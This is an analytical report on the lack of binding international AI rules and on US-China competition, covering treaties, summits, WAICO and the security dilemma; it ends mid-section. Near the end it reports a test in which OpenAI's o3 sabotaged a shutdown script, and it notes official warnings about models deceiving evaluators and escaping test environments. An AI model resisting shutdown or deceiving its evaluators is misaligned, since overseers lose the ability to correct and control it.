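# The lack of binding international rules for AI and its effect on competition between the United States and China

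## What international rules on AI exist, and what they leave out

International rules on artificial intelligence (AI) so far consist of one treaty that has not entered into force, a series of declarations that create no legal duties, and a few United Nations processes for study and discussion. No treaty in force limits how anyone in the United States or China trains the most advanced AI models, how capable those models may become, or when a company may release them. The two countries lead the field, and each has to plan around a rival that has accepted no outside limit. Domestic law fills part of this gap. The European Union has the most law on AI, China mainly regulates AI that reaches the public, and compliance with US federal policy on the most advanced models is voluntary.

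Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A company trains such a model by adjusting a very large set of numerical parameters, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model and alter it. Training and running a model both take compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres.

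A rule about frontier models could be triggered by how much compute a developer uses, what the finished model can do, who holds the weights, or when outsiders get access. Most existing rules are triggered by public access or particular uses, which explains many of their gaps.

### When a rule binds a state

A government that signs a treaty normally signals little more than support for the text, however strongly it is worded. The state consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, which in many countries requires a vote in the legislature. Even then, the state has no obligations under the detailed provisions until the treaty enters into force, usually once a set number of states have ratified it.

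Signing a treaty creates a limited obligation even before ratification. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, points to Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose.

A treaty's effect once in force depends on its scope (which activities and actors it covers) and its enforcement (who checks compliance and what happens after a breach). Declarations, principles and voluntary commitments, which lawyers call soft law, involve no ratification and create no legal obligation. They can still change behaviour, either through reputation or because legislators later copy them.

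### The international instruments

| Instrument | Legal force | Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI, 2024 | Treaty, not in force | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | Signed, not ratified | Not a signatory |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue on AI Governance | None: reports and discussion | Non-military AI | Voted against the Panel's membership | Voted for it |
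| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Soft law | Risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Soft law | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Declined | Signed |
| New Delhi summit declaration, 2026 | Soft law | Access, benefits, trustworthy AI | Signed | Signed |
| Military AI summit declaration, A Coruña, 2026 | Soft law | Responsible military use | Did not sign | Did not sign |
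| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Talks; legal form of the outcome still open | Weapons that select and attack targets | Takes part; opposed a mandate for a binding treaty | Party to the parent convention |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. In form, it is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, as the Council of Europe (2026) describes it, but its effect depends on ratification. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but only one ratification, by the EU in May.

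The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The Convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. If all four missing ratifications had arrived in December 2026, it would have entered into force in April 2027. China, which took no part in the drafting, could join only after the Convention enters into force, by invitation and with the unanimous consent of the existing parties.

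Governments benefit reputationally from signing a binding treaty, though its institutions have not yet started work. Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls this "expressive hard law".

If the Convention entered into force with the United States as a party, the United States, like every other party, would have to apply it to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The obligation is looser for all other private activity, which includes most of what frontier developers do. A party must "address risks and impacts" from that activity in a manner that fits the treaty's purpose, and it declares whether it will apply the treaty's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, the EU will do so through its own AI legislation, and Ukraine chose other measures. The United States has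 lodged no declaration.

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a report for the Global Public Policy Institute, treats most private-sector activity as exempt from the Convention and expects this to limit the Convention's effect. "Exempt" is perhaps a little strong, since each party has some obligation regarding this activity, but each party decides what that obligation is, so the practical difference may be small.

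Parties to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided that they respect other international law. National defence falls outside the treaty altogether. According to *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, a 2024 post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, the official commentary extends the security exemption to any type of entity. The exemption would therefore cover a private laboratory working for an intelligence agency. The treaty also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

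The treaty's enforcement is light. Parties report on their own measures within two years and periodically after that, set up domestic oversight bodies, and meet in a Conference of the Parties that can make recommendations. They settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The treaty creates no inspectorate, court or penalty, and it sets no limit on compute or capability that an inspectorate could check. Its drafters were writing a human rights treaty, so it would be unfair to call it a failed arms control treaty, but people sometimes cite it for a purpose it doesn't serve.

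In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to provide evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for discussion, both confined to non-military uses. According to a UN release, EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates through an open call. The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against and China in favour.

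The Panel's preliminary report appeared on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the main problem it identifies is that policymakers need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The Panel also found that more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines already exist. According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), it judged them fragmented and inconsistent, and found that people rarely test whether they work. A count of instruments, including the table above, therefore doesn't show how consistent or effective they are.

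The UN Scientific Panel can point out such problems but cannot prescribe a remedy, because its mandate is "strictly scientific, non-political". In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) doubts that anyone can stay non-political, because questions such as how states should build up compute are political from the start.

Governments met for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Assembly designed it to end in a summary by its co-chairs, so it could not produce a negotiated rule. The consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, may be more informative than the meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments seem to come to the UN wanting a share of the technology more than limits on it.

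At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries (including the United States and China) and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define thresholds of intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is the closest any summit has come to a limit on capability, but the promise is voluntary and each company sets its own thresholds. Later summits shifted towards economic benefit and access. China signed the Paris statement of February 2025 and the United States refused; a year later in New Delhi, both signed a broad declaration without concrete commitments. Neither country has refused consistently, and both seem willing to sign when a text requires little of them.

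American and Chinese support for international statements on military AI has declined since 2023. That year, both countries endorsed the call to action from the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague. The United States endorsed the follow-up text in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states present signed a non-binding declaration of principles. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

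The talks on autonomous weapons are the only ones in this list with a realistic route to a binding text. Once a person has activated these weapons, they select and attack targets without further human approval. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980, whose existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. However, there is no dedicated protocol with specific prohibitions. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, government experts had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but left its legal nature open.

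The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without settling that question. States gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a mandate.

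Even a strong protocol would have a limited effect on frontier models. It would regulate a function in a weapon, which may not use AI, and it would not apply to a developer training a model of any size.

### National rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and are binding. They apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. Providers are responsible for the generated content and the lawfulness of their training data, and those whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

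A separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, discusses the broader dangers. Earlier versions already covered loss of control, in which AI systems act outside the control of the people responsible for them and cause serious harm. The Framework is guidance, however, so a company that ignores it breaks no law.

In June 2026, a US executive order invited companies to give the government access to frontier models before release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the final text provides for up to 30 days of access, compared with 90 in an earlier draft, and expressly rules out treating the programme as mandatory or as a licensing regime. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, understood the order to apply only to models with a marked jump in hacking ability. In August, the White House called in the leading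 companies to clear up the remaining confusion about frontier rules, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the resulting rulebook was not made public.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI in general. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (later listed by the White House as SpaceX) committed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team that checks the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the other three. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but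 it is not legally binding.

The companies have since accepted dates. A Reuters report, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), gives them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards for those controls are in place, and the companies "will aim" to have had a board committee review compliance.

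It is less clear what the auditors will measure. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and that the companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace", or deliberately slow, AI development.

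The binding American rules come from the states. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, state laws require transparency plans and reports of critical incidents, and Illinois also requires safety audits. Congress is considering a similar federal bill, the FRONTIER Act.

The EU's AI Act is the most demanding of these laws, and it applies to American and Chinese companies that put models on the European market. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to provide documentation and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations (ten trillion trillion). The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft, but crossing this compute threshold does not stop the training run. The Act set August 2026 as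 the date when the European Commission would gain the power to fine these developers.

The EU is still issuing supporting detail for the Act. In October 2026 it listed the first harmonised standard, which covers quality management for high-risk systems. Using the standard is voluntary, as Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) explains, but a company that uses it is presumed to meet the matching requirement. Both the Act and the Convention leave a gap on national security. An EU document on EU Monitor confirms that the Act does not cover AI systems exclusively for national security purposes, whoever operates them.

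### A model that stays inside the company

An American company could train a model more capable than any on sale and, for six months, let only its own staff use it to write software and do further AI research. Rules that take effect when a model is released are hard to apply to this case. The case is important because a company could gain a large lead this way before anyone outside knew.

The Framework Convention is not in force, so it would not apply to the company's model today. If it were in force, the company could cite the research exclusion, which covers systems "not yet made available for use". The text does not specify whether giving a model to one's own employees makes it available. Even if it does, the US government would choose which measures applied, and work for a security agency would be exempt. Under the research exclusion, the parties would still have to exchange information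 "as appropriate" about significant risks, including those that arise in research. The UN Panel could describe the general problem, and the weapons talks would be relevant only if the model were used in a weapon.

The Interim Measures would not apply to a Chinese company in the same position unless it offered a service to the public. The Safety Governance Framework might guide the company's engineers, but it would not require them to disclose anything.

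Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's duties depend on what it plans to do with its model. The Act's preamble treats a model as not on the market if the developer uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that intends to sell the model in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the compute threshold, even if the model is not yet on sale. A developer that plans to keep the model to itself, or to sell it only outside Europe, probably does not have to notify the Commission.

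The White House Accord can reach AI models that a developer uses internally but never releases. Its signatories agreed to monitor their models "during training and deployment", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and that wording doesn't require a public release. An auditor could therefore examine an internal model. But the company hires the auditor, the findings go to the company's own board, and developers that didn't sign have made no such commitment. The June executive order does less here because its period of government access comes before a release, and these models are never released.

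Federal agencies have since added ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, has also called on companies to disclose incidents immediately. Neither measure is compulsory, but both are closer to the imagined model than the executive order is.

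California has the one binding rule aimed at the internal use of frontier models. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, large frontier developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Neither Chinese nor American officials could learn from any of these channels what a model in the other country can do.

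## Why no binding regime has formed

A binding regime sets rules that states must follow by law and usually includes some means of checking compliance. It could limit what American and Chinese developers build and give each government some information about the other's models, but neither government has accepted one. The US government thinks it is ahead and doesn't want to give up its lead, while the Chinese government suspects that new limits would keep it behind. The two also prefer different forums, the technology is hard to define in a treaty, and treaties take years. Negotiators could probably manage these last three problems if both governments wanted an agreement.

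### The leader's incentive

A government that believes its companies are ahead can let them continue. If it accepts an international limit and its rival cheats, it may lose the lead. Even if both sides comply, it gives up advances it expected to make first. It can also regulate its companies at home without giving another government a say. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argues that the United States therefore has no incentive to constrain its industry through international agreements, and that for now it prefers to shield the industry from any regulation.

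President Trump's statements of September 2026 fit this account closely. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI development to be paced so that safety work could keep up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Trump rejected the idea the next day, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that authorities "can put guardrails" on AI but thought that "negative forces" were exaggerating risks that might never materialise, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. A day later he called the warnings a hoax and said that robots would not take over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

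On 26 September, after a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes his reason for refusing to open up American AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

Trump's position rests on a belief about the lead and a belief that the danger is small. Both matter, because someone who thought the danger was large could use a one-year lead to work on safety. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected to the proposal as "regulatory capture" (rules that protect established companies from newer rivals) and told worried companies to slow down by themselves. But a company that slowed down alone would bear the whole burden, and Amodei had already said that voluntary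 action by one company would not be enough.

The size of the American lead is hard to judge. Trump gave no measure for his estimate. The Associated Press reports that Chinese models are often cheaper and by some measures just as capable (*Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), a paper for the American think tank the National Institute for Public Policy, places China behind in both foundation models and the hardware to run them. It concludes that China would gain from slowing everyone else down while trying to speed itself up.

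The United States might change its mind about binding rules if it came to see the danger from AI as serious, or if it stopped expecting its lead over China to last. A country that expects a rival to overtake it has some reason to want limits in place first. It also has a reason to develop AI faster, so a shrinking lead would not necessarily make an agreement more likely.

### The follower's incentive

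Whether a limit on AI helps or hurts the country that is behind depends on its design. Suppose American developers are twelve months ahead and both countries progress at the same speed. If the two governments cap capability at today's American level, Chinese developers catch up within a year. If they agree to halve the speed of progress, Chinese developers need two years to reach that level, and by then American developers have advanced beyond it. A complete freeze preserves the American lead for as long as the agreement lasts. Trump seems to have something like the cap in mind when he says that China wants to stop American progress, while Chinese commentators have worried about China being held at its current level.

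The Chinese government responded to the proposed slowdown more vaguely than Trump did. On 14 September, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about the proposal and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. The spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts at AI governance, according to the English text of Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). In the state newspaper Global Times' version, *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, he warns against "threat narratives". In both versions he calls for open and inclusive development but does not say whether developers should slow down.

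Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Guo was responding to the framing and took no position on any specific pacing mechanism. This seems right. Beijing has not accepted binding limits on its frontier developers, but Guo's reply leaves it more room to accept them than Trump's statements leave Washington.

State media were harsher, with a Global Times editorial of 13 September calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, attributes the phrase to Xi himself, but the Associated Press traces it to the editorial. The source matters because an editorial commits the Chinese government to much less than a statement by its leader.

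The editorial's suspicion has some basis. Amodei had asked in one essay for both pacing and continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, in comments to the Associated Press, "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if Washington wants China's help on safety while restricting its access to compute. Zhao expects Beijing to judge any such proposal by its competitive effects as well as its safety benefits. Chatham House says China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes.

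One partial remedy is to discuss safety and chips separately. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested this before the first talks, in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, because it might create a better atmosphere. But Chinese negotiators would still know about the chip restrictions. A limit that allowed China to catch up would meet Beijing's objection more directly but give Washington even less reason to sign. As long as both governments care mainly about who is ahead, there may be no terms that suit both.

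### Different forums

The Chinese government wants international AI governance to centre on the United Nations. Xi said in July 2026 that developing and governing AI should be a global effort, according to Ng and Chan's *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (2026). In November, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged countries not to form exclusive groups or impose ideological restrictions, as UA.News reported in *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*.

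The US government has moved away from international bodies and agreements. It voted against the membership of the UN's scientific panel on AI and, as Chatham House notes, has withdrawn from the World Health Organization and from climate accords. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. Washington does promote Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supply chains for chips and AI and avoid dependence on China.

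China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. By August it had 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Pakistan, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). No member of the G7 or the EU had joined, and The Business Times' *Waico* says Western observers tend to regard it as a show.

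WAICO may not legally exist yet. Its agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. China was the first to ratify, in November, when the organisation already had 38 founding members, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026) in Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. If no other state has ratified, the agreement is still at least one ratification short. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the article may mix up the two.

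WAICO's tasks are mostly about spreading AI. Under the agreement, it will match countries that need AI services with those that supply them, build skills and infrastructure, encourage open-source development and align technical standards. It covers only civilian AI. None of the functions Magliveras lists limits compute or capability. But he thinks WAICO could adopt legally binding principles without a further treaty, which would make it more than a discussion forum.

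Its voting rules still make American membership unlikely. The Council decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. With 38 members, 26 would form a quorum, so as few as 18 votes could carry a decision. China could also be outvoted in theory, but it has much more influence over the other members than the United States does. Dodge and Hochberg expect a structure in which China sets the rules, while SESEC, a European standardisation project in China, leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

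China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, nevertheless invited the United States to join in November, as UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports. Washington can reach a bilateral agreement with Beijing without joining or settling which global body should govern AI, and the two governments have already agreed to hold a dialogue. The dispute over forums is therefore a bigger obstacle to a worldwide regime than to a bilateral one.

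### A technology that is hard to define and cap

Arms control agreements often limit things that inspectors can count, such as missiles or warheads. Dodge and Hochberg argue that this method does not work for AI, because one model can do legal work, write phishing emails and help design proteins without any change that an inspector could see. In their view, countries compete over an industrial base of chips, factories, electricity and skilled people. A treaty that capped all of this would restrict much of the ordinary economy.

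Negotiators could instead use a proxy, as the EU's AI Act does with its threshold for training compute. But proxies have their own problems. Dodge and Hochberg point to R1, a model that could compete with leading American systems on many tasks. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025 and reportedly trained it for under $6 million. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly trained R1 on the outputs of Western models, a technique called distillation. If so, a compute cap might catch an original model but miss a cheaper one trained on its outputs.

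Open-weight models add a difficulty because a limit on dangerous capabilities would have to apply before release, during training or testing. Zhao points out that once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer has little ability to withdraw or control the copies. Chinese regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind a public service, but China's rules give outside evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory. American federal policy is still voluntary. Both countries would therefore need new domestic law to carry out a treaty that applied during training.

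Governments would also need people who could enforce a binding treaty. Companies build most frontier models, and a treaty binds companies only through their governments. Chatham House cites industry estimates that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026. The EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, and Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years. These sums buy very different things, so the comparison is rough. More importantly, Chatham House says regulators often lack the computing resources, staff and legal power to test companies' models independently. Money and legislation could fix much of this, but AI would still be general-purpose, so any cap will probably have to cover something narrower than "AI".

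### Slow treaties and fast models

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 senators can always block one. Congress is divided over AI and has passed little regulation of it, so a treaty that imposed real costs on American companies would be hard to ratify. Talks at the UN have a similar problem because they usually aim for consensus, and Chatham House warns that this favours texts that commit countries to little.

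AI changes within months, while a treaty can take years to enter into force. Amodei predicted in September 2026 that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months. By then, the Council of Europe's convention on AI had been open for signature for two years and had not entered into force. If negotiators wrote today's definition of a dangerous model into a treaty, the definition might be out of date before the treaty took effect.

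WAICO is a counterexample, since its founders went from a public proposal to a signed agreement in less than a year and China ratified it within four months. The agreement requires little of its members, which no doubt helped. Speed seems to depend at least partly on how much a treaty requires of the states that sign it. Governments can also get around the formal delays, but only if they already want an agreement. An American president can make some international agreements without the Senate, although a successor can abandon them. A treaty can also leave technical thresholds to a body that updates them.

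### The case that a treaty would be a mistake

Dodge and Hochberg argue that a treaty is unlikely and that the United States should not want one, mainly because Beijing "intends to cheat". An American company that agreed to limits would have to follow them, because American courts enforce the law against both companies and the government. In China, they argue, the Communist Party would make sure that developers could ignore the same rules. A treaty would then slow only the United States, which is ahead.

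Critics of a binding AI treaty draw much of their evidence from history. Germany violated the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet Union had a poor record of compliance with arms control, and China has, they say, avoided its obligations under trade agreements. They also argue that a country that keeps a treaty learns less about the restricted technology than one that secretly keeps developing it. Another of their examples is the Atoms for Peace programme, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to spread peaceful nuclear technology. Some of the material and expertise ended up in weapons programmes, and they fear that cooperation on AI would spread dangerous capabilities in the same way.

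The paper's alternative is for the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise, and to develop AI as fast as possible. It cites estimates that the West's hold on these inputs could last another five to ten years. The paper discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing the arguments about counting and inspection. This is a reason to check the details, but whether the arguments are sound doesn't depend on who wrote them.

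The point about unequal compliance is the strongest of these. A Chinese laboratory that broke an agreement with the party's approval would have little to fear from courts or the press at home, and an American president could not assume that anyone would expose the breach. But the paper gives no direct evidence of what Beijing intends to do about AI, and its historical cases support a narrower conclusion than the one it draws. As Dodge and Hochberg themselves say, the other powers knew about Germany's violations and lacked the will to respond. This is a reason to avoid treaties without enforcement, but it doesn't show that every treaty would fail, particularly one that let the United States resume development as soon as it detected a breach.

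Their objection to a treaty is also in some tension with their alternative. They write that compute, weights and talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", yet they want Washington to control who gets them. Both claims can be true, because a country can refuse to export chips much more easily than it can count them inside a rival's data centres. But they admit that the present controls are widely evaded, and smuggling and hidden purchases would be a problem for a policy of denial as well as for a treaty.

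Chatham House agrees with much of this diagnosis. It considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both countries at present, partly because China resists inspection. It differs in giving American policy a large share of the responsibility and in thinking the deadlock could end. In its view, lasting rules may emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly more politically damaging than coordinating. This is plausible, but the crisis might be the event that the rules should have prevented, and each government might blame the other for it.

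### Shared danger

The case against a treaty rests on the premise that AI is a source of power that mostly benefits whoever has more of it. That premise may not hold if humans lose control of an AI system, because the system could harm both countries regardless of which one had trained it. Faster development in the United States could then make Americans less safe even if China fell further behind, and a government might accept limits on its own development to limit its rival's.

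Dodge and Hochberg cite some evidence for this concern from a 2025 test in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave OpenAI's o3 model a task and then tried to shut it down. The model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. The scenarios were contrived and the model is now old, so the results provide little evidence of how often current systems would behave this way. Still, Dodge and Hochberg take them as a sign that AI systems may begin to act to protect themselves, and then recommend going as fast as possible. They never really explain how a country that hurried would avoid being harmed by its own models.

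Officials in both countries have begun to name similar risks. Zhao notes that China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns of models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators and break out of test environments. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable agents and cyber threats from non-state actors as subjects for talks with Beijing.

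An agreement on non-state actors would be easier to reach than one on loss of control. Neither government wants criminals or terrorists to obtain a powerful model, and both can improve security against them without slowing their own developers. Measures against loss of control might require developers to stop or wait, which Trump has refused. Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the statement required neither side to give up a capability it was counting on, and little further cooperation followed.

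A shared danger can change policy only if both governments believe in it at about the same time. Trump has said that he does not expect AI to take over. Chatham House argues more broadly that countries cannot negotiate limits without some common assessment of the risk, and that the companies building the models still control most of the testing. Better evidence that outsiders could check might therefore do more to bring about a treaty than more drafting would.

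### Which obstacles could change

The largest obstacle today is probably the United States' incentive to avoid binding limits while it leads in AI. Most of the leading developers are American, so a regime without the United States would leave out much of the most advanced AI. But the incentive depends on what American leaders believe about their country's lead and the dangers of AI, and either belief could change quickly after a serious accident or a Chinese breakthrough.

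The next obstacle is China's fear of being held in second place, which also depends on who leads. If Chinese developers moved ahead, the two governments might well swap positions, with Washington favoring a cap and Beijing worrying that it would help its rival. Distrust would fade more slowly, because Americans who came to fear loss of control would still have to decide whether Beijing would keep its word. How much that distrust matters depends on what inspectors could detect.

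The general-purpose nature of AI is the most permanent obstacle, but it ranks only third because negotiators can limit chips, training runs or particular uses without defining AI as a whole. The Senate's two-thirds rule is almost as permanent, and it would matter most if a president wanted a treaty that more than a third of the Senate opposed. The dispute over forums ranks last because the United States and China could disagree about WAICO and the UN for years and still sign a bilateral agreement.

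## How the security dilemma works between the United States and China

Two governments that want only to be safe can still end up in an arms race. Each takes steps to protect itself, those steps make the other less safe, and the other responds in kind. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. The case for shared rules is much stronger if the United States and China are in this situation, because rules can remove some of the fear that leads them to arm. Rules do much less if one country is arming because it wants to be dominant.

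### The theory

Herz (1950) coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group worries that another will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to protect itself. This makes the other groups less secure, and they prepare for the worst. The competition continues because no group ever feels entirely secure. Herz thought the problem was as old as human society and saw the nuclear standoff of his day as an extreme case.

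In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asks why, given the security dilemma, we are not all dead. Part of his answer is that a country that would survive a rival's breach of an agreement can wait to see what the rival does, while a more fragile country has to arm first. One of his examples is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead in that weapon, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain.

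Jervis also cites a British army memo of 1903 about a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built one and Russia did not, Britain would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia built alone, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would waste money and be no safer. The memo concluded that Britain should build, but its author never considered that neither country might. In arguing for pressing ahead with AI in 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent also did not discuss what would happen if both the United States and China paused. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

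In Jervis's account, one of the two main factors in the strength of the dilemma is whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of offence, an arms race tends to die down, because each reply can be smaller than the step that provoked it. If attackers have the advantage, each side has to match the other quickly, and in a crisis it may do better to strike first than to wait.

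The other variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and it gets some warning when a neighbour starts to buy weapons for attack. Governments can also agree to ban offensive weapons. Jervis combined the two variables to describe four possible worlds.

| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
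|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look the same** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and may strike first | A dilemma remains, but both sides can probably be safe enough |
| **Offence and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get some warning | Doubly stable |

Leaders' beliefs about the balance can matter as much as the real balance. Before 1914, European leaders thought that attackers had a large advantage, and they formed alliances and planned their mobilisations accordingly. In the war, trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage instead. Jervis thinks that if the leaders had understood the technology they already had, they would have been living in the doubly stable world.

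### Offence and defence in AI

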